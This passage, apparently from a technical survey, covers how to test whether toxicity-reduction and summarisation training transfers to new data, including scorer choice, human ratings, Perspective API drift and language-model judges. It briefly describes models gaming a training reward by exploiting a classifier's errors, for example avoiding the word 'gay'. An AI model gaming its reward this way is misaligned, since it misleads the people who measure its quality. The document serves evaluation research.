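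DAPT continues GPT-2's pretraining on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. GeDi uses a second language model to estimate, for each possible next word, whether it would make the text toxic. DExperts combines GPT-2 with two more models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. If z, z⁻ and z⁺ are the scores that the three models give to the possible next tokens, DExperts samples from

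softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

with α set to 2. A word becomes less likely if the toxic model favours it more than the non-toxic model does.

Quark's gain transferred completely, as measured by Perspective. Toxicity probability fell by 0.485 on the source data and by 0.592 on WritingPrompts, where untreated GPT-2 started from a higher probability. PPO's gain also transferred. But both methods trained against Perspective, so these figures cannot show whether the text became less toxic or only scored better on Perspective.

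RealToxicityPrompts, which Lu and colleagues call "in-domain", is in-domain only for Quark and PPO. DExperts was trained on online comments, so both datasets are out-of-domain for it. It removed about three quarters of GPT-2's toxicity on each. This is useful evidence of transfer because DExperts was never trained against Perspective's scores.

Toxicity should be measured together with fluency, because incoherent text is seldom insulting. On WritingPrompts, for example, GeDi almost equalled PPO on toxicity, but its perplexity was seven times that of untreated GPT-2.

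However, the perplexity column in Lu and colleagues' table may mix two ways of measuring. Most of the table's RealToxicityPrompts results come from Liu and colleagues and match the original, except that untreated GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25.5 in the original and 11.3 in the later table. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% from the original baseline (25.5 to 32.4), and PPO raised it by 26% from the later one (11.3 to 14.3). Comparing 32.4 directly with 14.3 would suggest a much bigger difference in fluency than these similar rises do.

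### What human raters found

Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare Quark's continuations with those from each of the other methods, using 100 prompts from each dataset. Three raters judged each pair. The table shows how often they found one continuation less toxic than the other.

| Quark compared with | RealToxicityPrompts: Quark less toxic | RealToxicityPrompts: other less toxic | WritingPrompts: Quark less toxic | WritingPrompts: other less toxic |
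|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 21% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

In human ratings, Quark's lead over untreated GPT-2 was 14 points on the source data and 12 points on stories. Each figure is based on at most 200 comparisons, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings support the conclusion that the gain transferred, but they show a much smaller gain than the Perspective scores do.

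Raters' judgements of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts put Quark level with PPO and DAPT, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found it less toxic than every other method on both datasets. The tie with DAPT is surprising, because DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times as high as Quark's. This is probably because raters saw randomly chosen continuations, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2 would reach a toxicity probability of 0.52 with only about 3% of its continuations toxic, and most pairs would contain nothing toxic to compare. A better design would show raters the continuation from each model that scored highest for toxicity, as well as a random one.

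The raters' fluency judgements of GeDi broadly matched its perplexity scores. For stories, the raters found Quark more fluent in 41% of comparisons and GeDi more fluent in 14%.

### How the choice of source prompts changes the result

Using toxic prompts for the source test can reverse the pattern, so that toxicity falls more on the source prompts than on new ones. Xu and colleagues had GPT-2 write 130,000 texts from their set of very toxic prompts and fine-tuned a second GPT-2 on those texts. They then steered the original model away from words that the second was likely to produce. With one decoding setting, average toxicity fell from 49% to 26% on the toxic prompts and from 22% to 14% on WritingPrompts.

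The improvement on stories was a third as large in percentage points. But stories had much less toxicity to start with, and the proportional reductions were closer, at 47% and 35%. Quark's source test used non-toxic prompts, on which GPT-2 was less toxic than on stories, so its improvement looked larger on stories. A tester should therefore say which part of RealToxicityPrompts served as the source. Xu and colleagues built their toxic model with the same toxic prompts they used to test the method, so their source result comes from prompts that were not held out.

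### Groups and types of toxicity missing from the training data

A model could learn to avoid insulting the groups in its training data and still insult other groups. To test this, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset for training. For testing, they used ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of statements about social groups in which the hostility is often implied. The test covered the same four subjects, plus physical and mental disability, which the training examples left out.

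Their method first fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on the hate speech to make a toxic copy. It then generates text by favouring words with a high value of

log p_base − log p_toxic

where p_base is the probability under the original GPT-2 XL and p_toxic is the probability under the toxic copy. The resulting text is unusually free of whatever the copy learned from the hate speech. Other models can then train on it. The table gives toxicity probability at the higher of two learning rates, with a classifier called Detoxify as the scorer.

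| Model | Subjects in training: before | Subjects in training: after | Disability: before | Disability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The gain carried over almost completely for Falcon and mostly for LLaMA2, and for OPT it was larger on the new data. However, some of the gain was unrelated to hate speech. As a control, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues trained the same models on ordinary text from GPT-2 XL. This alone lowered Falcon's figures from 0.60 to 0.46 and from 0.53 to 0.40, about half the effect of the full method, but barely changed LLaMA2's. A control of this kind is worth including in any detoxification test, because a general move towards blander text will otherwise look like excellent transfer.

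The training also made LLaMA2's text less varied, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.42 to 0.24, and lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%. The disability examples were not entirely new, because the researchers chose their settings using average toxicity over all the subjects in the validation data, which seems to have included disability.

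Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, repeated the test with a method that rewrites hate speech into inoffensive text and trains on that. LLaMA2's toxicity probability fell from 0.59 to 0.16 on the four training subjects and from 0.55 to 0.18 on disability, but its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Detoxify helped to select the rewritten training texts and also scored the test, so the result is not fully independent. Shao and colleagues describe the shift as a change of category that falls short of a full change of domain. This is a fair description of both experiments, because they change the target of the hostility but take the test statements for seen and unseen groups from the same dataset.

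Leaving out only one group is also risky, since some groups may be easier than others. It would be better to leave out each group in turn and report the results separately.

The same applies to types of toxicity. Cho and colleagues point out that of the 15,294 toxic comments in Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments, a popular training set, 8,449 are obscene and only 478 contain threats. They found a single direction in GPT-2's internal activity that marked toxicity, and subtracting it lowered average toxicity on the challenge prompts from 0.42 to 0.22. Average toxicity fell to 0.09 when they used separate directions for insults, threats and other types, though this method also adjusted its strength at each token, which may account for part of the improvement. An overall score can easily hide a failure on a rare type, so a training set with few threats calls for a separate test on threats.

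### From English to other languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts. Some are professional translations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written to draw out toxicity specific to one culture. The figures below are averages over the languages.

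| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models probably improved less because Li and colleagues trained only a set of added parameters in them, under 2% of the total, but updated all the parameters of the two smallest models. Fluency fell somewhat in every model; mGPT's perplexity, for example, rose from 18.7 to 23.7.

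Li and colleagues examined individual neurons in mGPT to find out why English training worked in other languages. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. They trained a simple classifier on English comments to find neurons that promote toxic words, and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued English test prompts. Several of these raised the probability of related words in many languages at once. Suppressing these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language.

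The researchers changed the neurons directly and toxicity changed with them, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. This mechanism also explains why transfer was uneven. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which have relatively little pretraining data. Li and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal representation of each language matched its representation of English by testing whether it could be used to pick out the English version of a sentence. Toxicity fell more in languages with a closer match (a correlation of 0.73). This check takes little compute, and a tester could run it before training to predict which languages will need their own data.

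The neuron experiments covered only one model, mGPT, and one training method. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective supports, which excluded those with the least data, where transfer is likely to be worst. They also did not separate the translated prompts from the culture-specific ones. A model might well stop producing direct equivalents of English insults but still produce insults that have no English equivalent.

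### From counter-speech to web text

Scalena and colleagues changed more things at once between training and testing. They trained two chat models on DialoCONAN, a set of dialogues in which one side answers hate speech with reasoned objections. They trained one version of each model with SFT to imitate the answers, and another with reinforcement learning, using a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier as the reward model. They then tested the models on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the responses with Perspective.

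The share of toxic completions fell from 13% to 9% with SFT and to 10% with reinforcement learning for RedPajama 3B. For Falcon 7B it fell from 10% to 8% with both. (The published column has a percent sign above values such as 0.13, which are almost certainly proportions.)

Using a different classifier for the test is a strength of this design. But Scalena and colleagues did not report toxicity on held-out dialogues, so the share of the gain that transferred is unknown. The small improvement in the test could be due to poor transfer, a small gain on the dialogues themselves, or low toxicity before training. Testing the baseline and trained models on held-out dialogues as well, with both classifiers, would have distinguished between these explanations.

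### Toxic text and harmful requests

A model fails a test of toxic continuation when it turns harmless text into abuse. To avoid this, it needs to make certain words and ideas less likely. A test of harmful compliance measures whether the model helps when a user asks for something dangerous. To pass, the model must recognise what the user wants and decline, even when the request is polite.

Evidence from other languages suggests that lower toxicity and refusal of malicious instructions can transfer differently. Li and colleagues found that training against toxic continuations in English worked in many languages. However, they cite several earlier studies in which training to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese, which has plenty of pretraining data. Those studies used other models and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is still a strong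 reason not to infer one result from the other. Only tests with harmful requests can show whether refusal training transfers between categories of request, such as from fraud to weapons.

A model that refuses every request will pass a compliance test, and its refusals will also score as non-toxic. Both kinds of test therefore need some harmless requests to show whether the model is still useful.

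### Test sets for current chat models

RealToxicityPrompts is meant for models that simply continue text. A chat model that receives half a sentence may finish it, ask what the user wants or object to it. In one example from Scalena and colleagues, the fine-tuned Falcon model answered a racist prompt by calling it offensive, and the reply scored 0.13 on Perspective. This is good behaviour for a chat model, but it reveals little about what the model would write if it continued the text. The tester should give both the baseline and the trained model the same instruction to continue the text, and count refusals separately.

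Chat models also leave less room for improvement. The two in that experiment, which date from 2023, produced toxic completions for only 13% and 10% of toxic prompts before detoxification. The 10,000 non-toxic prompts are now probably most useful for training that starts from a base model. For a current chat model, they can still be used to check that new training has not increased toxicity. The toxic and challenge prompts are more likely to show a difference, although the models' pretraining data may include them, since the dataset has been public since 2020. Old scores are a poor basis for comparison because Google has changed Perspective over the years and is closing it.

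WritingPrompts remains useful because people ask chat models for stories. Continuations of 20 tokens are too short for stories, where problems may take a few hundred tokens to appear. The scorer must also be able to distinguish a toxic story from one that only contains a nasty character.

ToxiGen is a good choice for testing implied hostility towards particular groups, which a model may produce even after it has stopped using slurs. RTP-LX is useful for other languages because it includes culture-specific prompts. Testers should report results on these separately from results on the translated prompts. PolygloToxicityPrompts, another multilingual set from 2024, could provide a second sample. Models tested on it were more toxic in languages with less data, so a chat model is most likely to have room to improve in those languages.

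## Choosing a scorer for toxicity and for summary quality

An independent transfer test needs both new prompts and a scorer that was not used in training. If the same classifier supplies the training reward and the test score, a model that has learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes can score well on new prompts even if people find its text no better.

### Independence from the training reward

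It helps to split the score of an output y into two parts:

s(y) = q(y) + e(y)

Here q is the quality that people care about, and e is the scorer's error. Training against s rewards an increase in either. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly penalises the word "gay". A model can then earn reward by avoiding the word, and the classifier will report lower toxicity on both web text and stories because it makes the same mistake on both. Any other scorer will also have errors, but the model has not been trained to exploit them unless the two scorers learned from similar data.

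Quark is the clearest case because it uses Perspective as both reward and test score. Other studies depend on the scorer less directly. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts, used Perspective to find the 500 most toxic, and had GPT-4 rewrite those in respectful language. It then calculated the average difference between GPT-2's internal activity on the two versions and added it to the model's activity as GPT-2 generated text. Toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, also measured with Perspective, fell from 0.567 to 0.061.

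Perspective only chose the examples here, so its errors had less influence than if it had supplied the reward. But if it had wrongly flagged harmless texts about gay people as toxic, the method would have steered the model away from such texts, and the model's Perspective scores would have improved as a result. Li, Jiang and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, a sensible precaution.

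In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a method in which a model with 1.4 billion parameters generated up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first that a toxicity filter accepted. They trained a separate classifier for the filter so that they would not use Perspective for both filtering and scoring. For another method, they used Perspective to remove toxic documents from the pretraining data because it most closely matched the test metric, but that close match is also a good reason to distrust the resulting score.

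Two scorers with different names may still have been trained on the same labels. The separate filter was trained on Civil Comments, whose toxicity labels come from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, also trained their detoxification reward model on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Detoxify, the most widely used open toxicity classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments too. For a model trained against such a reward, a good score on Detoxify is better evidence than a good score from the reward model itself, but both scorers may reflect the same biases from Jigsaw's annotators.

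### What human ratings add

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, covering the untreated model and the detoxified versions. At least three annotators labelled each one as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. Detoxified models rarely produce text with a high toxicity score, so the researchers sampled high-scoring continuations more often than they occurred, then weighted the labels to correct the averages.

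Annotators found that the methods reduced toxicity, and models with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings too. Perspective was therefore a reasonable guide to large improvements, but it was much worse at identifying the toxicity that remained. After strong detoxification, annotators judged most continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75 to be not toxic.

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 90 of them along with 18 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms are false. If training cuts the number of toxic outputs to 5, the classifier still flags about 20 harmless ones, and roughly 80% of its alarms are false. After that, the score can improve mainly because the model produces less of the harmless text that the classifier flags.

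Much of that harmless text is probably about minorities. After the strictest filtering of the pretraining data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

People also disagree about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was 0.48 across all the models, so one rater per text is too few. Rating toxic text can also be distressing, so Welbl and colleagues let annotators opt out or split their time between this and other tasks.

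### Damage that a toxicity score does not show

A biased filter or reward can make a model worse at handling text about minorities. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised both, but the loss for women rose more. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the largest increase, although the unfiltered model had predicted it best.

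Filtering also widened the gap in how well the model predicted tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model was already worse on African-American English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77). *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from other methods, including fine-tuning on non-toxic text and using a classifier to steer the output. It also reports that stronger detoxification made the bias worse.

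Perspective also exaggerated the difference in toxicity between dialects. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and collected human ratings for 100 continuations per model and dialect.

| Model | Prompts | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
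| Filtered | African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Filtered | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a small difference between dialects could exist, but they don't support the large difference in Perspective's scores. If the target data contained more African-American English than the source data, Perspective's error alone could look like a failure to transfer.

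Loss can also miss this kind of damage. Consider a filter that rejects outputs until it accepts one, and that accepts any given text y with a probability a(y) of at least ε. The filtered model then produces y with probability

p′(y) = p(y) · a(y) / Z

where p is the original probability and Z, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1. So p′(y) is at least ε · p(y), and for a text of n tokens the loss per token can rise by no more than −ln(ε)/n. If the filter rejects 99% of texts about women, ε is 0.01, and for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.046. The model would hardly ever write about women, but its loss would barely change. It is therefore worth counting how often the outputs mention each group before and after training.

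### What Perspective measures

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service for moderating online comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

The toxicity score expresses how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic. It does not measure severity, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. Nor is the score the probability that a given model output is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. If only 3% of a model's outputs are toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of

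(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.03 / 0.97) = 0.07

or a probability of about 7%, even if the classifier is otherwise accurate. The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore only a convention, and a gain that appears at 0.5 but vanishes at 0.7 needs a closer look.

Several other features of Perspective can distort a transfer test:

- It scores only the first 501 characters. If a story turns abusive after that, the score will not change, so longer outputs need splitting into parts.
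- It ignores context. It tends to flag replies that argue against hate speech and to miss hostility that is only implied, so it suits neither counter-speech nor ToxiGen.
- Its scale differs between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model tested in Hindi could appear to have little toxicity to remove.
- It can react to a word cut short. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after 20 tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end. They removed incomplete final sentences and used longer continuations, which also tended to bring Perspective closer to the human ratings.

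### How the scores changed over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always announcing it, and users could not choose an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Gehman and colleagues had originally chosen 25,000 full sentences from the most toxic quarter of the scale. After rescoring, only about 5,000 sentences in the whole dataset scored that high.

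Many of the changes were corrections. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some prompts containing strong swearwords rose from around 0.1 to 0.8 or more. The new version was probably the better classifier, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

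The effect on rankings was also large. HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models on the same tests, had toxicity results for 37 models. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, and 24 models changed places on its main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic. Only 13 models had a new score, and the others moved because those 13 did. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs.

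The error can be as large as the gain under test. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text. Comparing a baseline score from an old paper with a new model's score from the scorer's current version could therefore show an improvement of nearly ten points that training did not cause. Scores for different methods changed by different amounts, so subtracting a constant would not correct the comparison.

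Rescoring the outputs but keeping the old labels for the prompts is also a mistake. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, toxicity came out higher for toxic and non-toxic prompts alike. We would expect this if the 10,000 relabelled prompts were milder than the other toxic prompts but more toxic than the non-toxic ones, because moving them would raise the average of both groups. Li, Jiang and colleagues followed the advice to rescore the prompts before dividing them.

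Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs with their scores and the date of scoring. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a control set of texts each time. If the control scores change, all earlier results need rescoring.

### What the closure of Perspective changes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

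After the closure, researchers cannot score a new model on the same scale as the old results. If Detoxify gives a new method a toxicity probability of 0.05, for example, they cannot rank it against Quark's 0.035 from Perspective. They also cannot reproduce the published scores or test how a result changes with a longer continuation. Old experiments will remain usable only where the researchers saved the outputs, because another scorer can then grade both the baseline and the trained model.

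Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to obtain the original datasets, and some records may no longer be available. Users can run a replacement scorer on the same texts to check how closely its scores match Perspective's. But the archived scores were collected shortly before Perspective's closure, so they don't show how it scored texts in 2020 or 2022. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only for comparison with earlier work. Anyone who still has access to Perspective can also score their own stored outputs before the service ends.

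None of the replacements solves every problem:

- Detoxify has open weights, so a tester can keep one version indefinitely. However, it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its own documentation warns that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts harmful content into 13 categories. Its usual name, "omni-moderation-latest", can refer to a different model after an update. Karouzos and colleagues used this endpoint to score their safety experiment, so someone repeating the experiment later could get different results from identical text.
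- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with open weights that classify text according to a written policy. The tester can adapt the policy to the target data, but then the wording becomes part of the scorer and needs publishing with the result.

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. A good combination for a transfer test would be one open classifier that wasn't used in training, a guard model with a fixed policy, and human ratings of a sample. If the two automatic scorers disagree about whether the gain transferred, the human ratings can help decide.

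### People and ROUGE as scorers of summaries

Summary quality has no equivalent of Perspective, but ROUGE had a similar role for years. Stiennon and colleagues checked how well ROUGE predicted their labellers' choices. They used pairs of summaries written by the same model, so that a scorer could not do well just by detecting which model was better. The table shows how often each method picked the same summary as a labeller.

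| Pairs of summaries | Another labeller | ROUGE | Always choosing the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 6.7B SFT model | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B RLHF model | 60.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, 6.7B SFT model trained on news | 66.9% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

People also found the RLHF model's summaries harder to compare, with two labellers agreeing on only 60% of the pairs. But a scorer that could still measure quality should do better than ROUGE's 50%.

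On news, choosing the longer summary predicted an individual labeller's choice better than ROUGE did. However, ROUGE agreed with the combined view of several labellers 75% of the time, compared with 58% for length. These percentages come from a much smaller sample and have standard errors of seven to eight points, so they do not establish which scorer is better.

The figures for two labellers also show what to expect of a good scorer. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability p. Two of them then agree with probability

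p² + (1 − p)²

When labeller agreement is 70.8%, even a perfect scorer would match a single labeller only about 82% of the time. When agreement is 60.4%, that limit falls to about 73%. A judge that agrees with one person 70% of the time may therefore be doing poorly if the pairs are easy, or be close to the maximum if they are difficult.

ROUGE could badly distort a transfer test. On Reddit, the RLHF models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models, although people preferred their summaries. On news, the RLHF models had higher scores than the Reddit-trained SFT models, and people preferred their summaries there too. A tester who relied on ROUGE would therefore have found a small loss on the source data and a gain on the target data, so it would be meaningless to ask what share of the gain transferred. Models trained on news scored much higher still, because they had learned to imitate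 the highlights used as references for ROUGE.

Human ratings need quality control as well. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and compared the labels with their own. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Most batches also included comparisons between the SFT model's summaries and the human references. Like the control set for Perspective, these were a check on consistency, since a change in how often the SFT model won would have suggested that the labellers' standards were shifting.

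### Controlling for length

To separate the effect of length from that of quality on Reddit, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( u_A − u_B + c · log( length_A / length_B ) )

Here u_A and u_B are the quality of the two models, c is the effect of length, and σ is again the logistic function. Setting the last term to zero gives the estimated preference for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the RLHF models' win rate against the human references by about five percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

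For example, suppose that c is 1 and that a model with a win rate of 70% writes summaries 25% longer than the references. The win rate corresponds to 0.85 inside σ, and length accounts for log(1.25), or 0.22, of that. Subtracting it leaves 0.62, which gives a corrected win rate of 65%.

The value of c may differ between the two datasets. Length predicted the labellers' choices better on news than on Reddit, so the regression needs separate fits for the source and target data. If nearly all of the trained model's summaries are longer than the baseline's, it is better to generate new summaries with the same length limit for both models.

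### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is much cheaper than human labellers and does not depend on word overlap. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge in their summarisation tests. They gave it the trained model's summary and the human reference, and asked which better covered the most important points without irrelevant detail. They also told it to give the ranking that most people would give.

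Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so Karouzos and colleagues randomised the order. Suppose the judge picks whichever summary comes first in a share b of cases and otherwise picks the model's summary with probability w. With the model's summary always first, its measured win rate is (1 − b)w + b. With a random order, it is

(1 − b)w + b/2

If b is 20% and w is 70%, the measured rate is 76% with the model's summary always first, 56% with it always second, and 66% with a random order. Randomising the order therefore favours neither side, but still pulls the measured rate towards 50%. An increase in w from 50% to 70% would appear as 16 points instead of 20.

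The judge's position bias matters for transfer because it may be larger on long news articles than on short posts, which would make the gain on news look smaller. Running every comparison in both orders corrects for this. The share of pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order measures the bias on each dataset, and the tester can count those pairs as ties.

To validate the judge, Karouzos and colleagues collected human preferences for 60 pairs of answers from each of two Reddit forums, one on engineering and one on cooking. Three volunteers rated each set. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, excluding ties.

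| Comparison | Engineering: agreement | Engineering: kappa | Cooking: agreement | Cooking: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and judge | 78.0% | 0.55 | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Annotator 2 and judge | 72.5% | 0.23 | 80.0% | 0.30 |
| Annotator 3 and judge | 61.7% | 0.25 | 61.8% | 0.22 |
| Between annotators (average) | 69.3% | 0.25 | 77.2% | 0.30 |

The judge's agreement with people, 62% to 80%, was thus comparable to the 69% to 77% between people. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

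κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both parties chose at random but kept their overall preferences. On cooking, the second annotator's 80% looks best, but a kappa of 0.30 implies that chance alone would give 71%. The first annotator's 75% is stronger evidence for the judge, because chance would give only about 52%.

With 60 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about six points, so this check could detect only a very poor judge. The check also covered only answers to questions. For summaries, Karouzos and colleagues rely on earlier validation by Rafailov and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge. They therefore scored their Reddit-to-news results with a judge they had not compared with people on news summaries.

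A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect when a model repeats the same kind of summary across articles. Karouzos and colleagues trained one model on summaries from a larger model. It had a high win rate on news, but about 10% of its summaries followed a template that began with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human references. Counting repeated openings would reveal this.

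### Judging by the target community's standards

A general instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" may miss what readers of the target data expect. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from the engineering forum and tested it on the cooking forum. When one user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model's reply was mostly about fat running off the pan, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The usual judge tended to accept such answers because they were logical and informative.

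The researchers then changed the judge's instruction, telling it to act as a culinary expert and consider both helpfulness and style, including whether the answer used ordinary kitchen terms and avoided engineering jargon. The table shows win rates against the human answers on the cooking forum.

| Training | Usual judge | Judge told to check style | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.1% | 57.1% | −3.0 |
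| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% | −3.8 |
| SFT on both forums | 60.7% | 60.2% | −0.4 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.9% | 61.5% | −3.5 |
| SFT on a larger model's cooking answers | 76.0% | 77.6% | +1.6 |

Models trained only on engineering lost three to four points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the usual judge had missed part of the failure to transfer. However, the model trained on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, and it had no engineering style to penalise. The new instruction specified a "professional culinary persona", which people on a cooking forum do not necessarily have, so the judge may have rewarded polish as well as suitable style. Comparing both judges with cooks' preferences would show which was closer to the community's standard.

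The experiment is still a good reason to try a second instruction. To keep the comparison fair, the tester should write this instruction before seeing the results, base it on what target readers say they want, and apply an equivalent one to the source data.

### Validating a scorer on the target data

Agreement with people on the baseline's outputs is not enough. In terms of the split at the start of this section,

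measured gain = true gain + (average error on trained model − average error on baseline)

When a scorer is used to compare a model before and after training, a constant error cancels out, but an error that changes with training does not. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of the baseline's outputs and 2% of the trained model's outputs as toxic, while human raters label 6% and 4%. The classifier overcounts toxic outputs from the baseline and undercounts them from the trained model, so the measured improvement is eight percentage points instead of two.

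1. List everything that influenced the training: the reward model, any filter, the source of the labels and any model that wrote or selected examples. Choose a scorer that shares as little of this as possible.
2. Fix the scorer's version, instructions, threshold and settings before the test. Save every output so that another scorer can grade it later.
3. Draw outputs from the baseline and the trained model on both source and target data, which makes four groups. About 200 from each group is a reasonable start, since an agreement rate of 70% then has a standard error of about three points.
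4. For toxicity, include extra outputs with high scores and weight the results afterwards. If 2% of outputs score high and people find 40% of those toxic, along with 1% of the rest, the overall estimate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.8%.
5. Have at least three people rate each output without knowing which model wrote it. For summaries, show pairs in random order and use the same instructions as for the judge. Calculate how often the raters agree with one another.
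6. Compare the scorer with the raters separately in each of the four groups. Then calculate the gain from the human ratings and from the scorer on the same outputs. If the two differ much more on the target data than on the source data, the scorer is not suitable for measuring transfer.
7. Test the scorer on cases with a known answer. For toxicity, include harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", replies that object to hate speech, and stories with an unpleasant character. For summaries, swap the order, add padding that contains no information, and change a fact.
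8. Score a small control set at the start and end of the experiment. If its scores have changed, grade all the saved outputs again with one version.
9. If the scorer fails in any group, use human ratings for the main result in all four, so that the scorer stays the same.

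## Calculating how much of a gain transferred

The usual ways of combining the four scores from a transfer test can lead to opposite conclusions. For one model trained with DPO, the most common measure suggests that transfer failed, while another shows that 94% of the gain carried over.

### The formulas

Let s(M, D) be the average score of model M on dataset D. A is the trained model, B the baseline, S the source data and T the target data.

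- The score on target data is s(A, T).
- The generalisation gap is s(A, S) − s(A, T).
- The transferred gain is s(A, T) − s(B, T).
- The gain ratio is [s(A, T) − s(B, T)] / [s(A, S) − s(B, S)].
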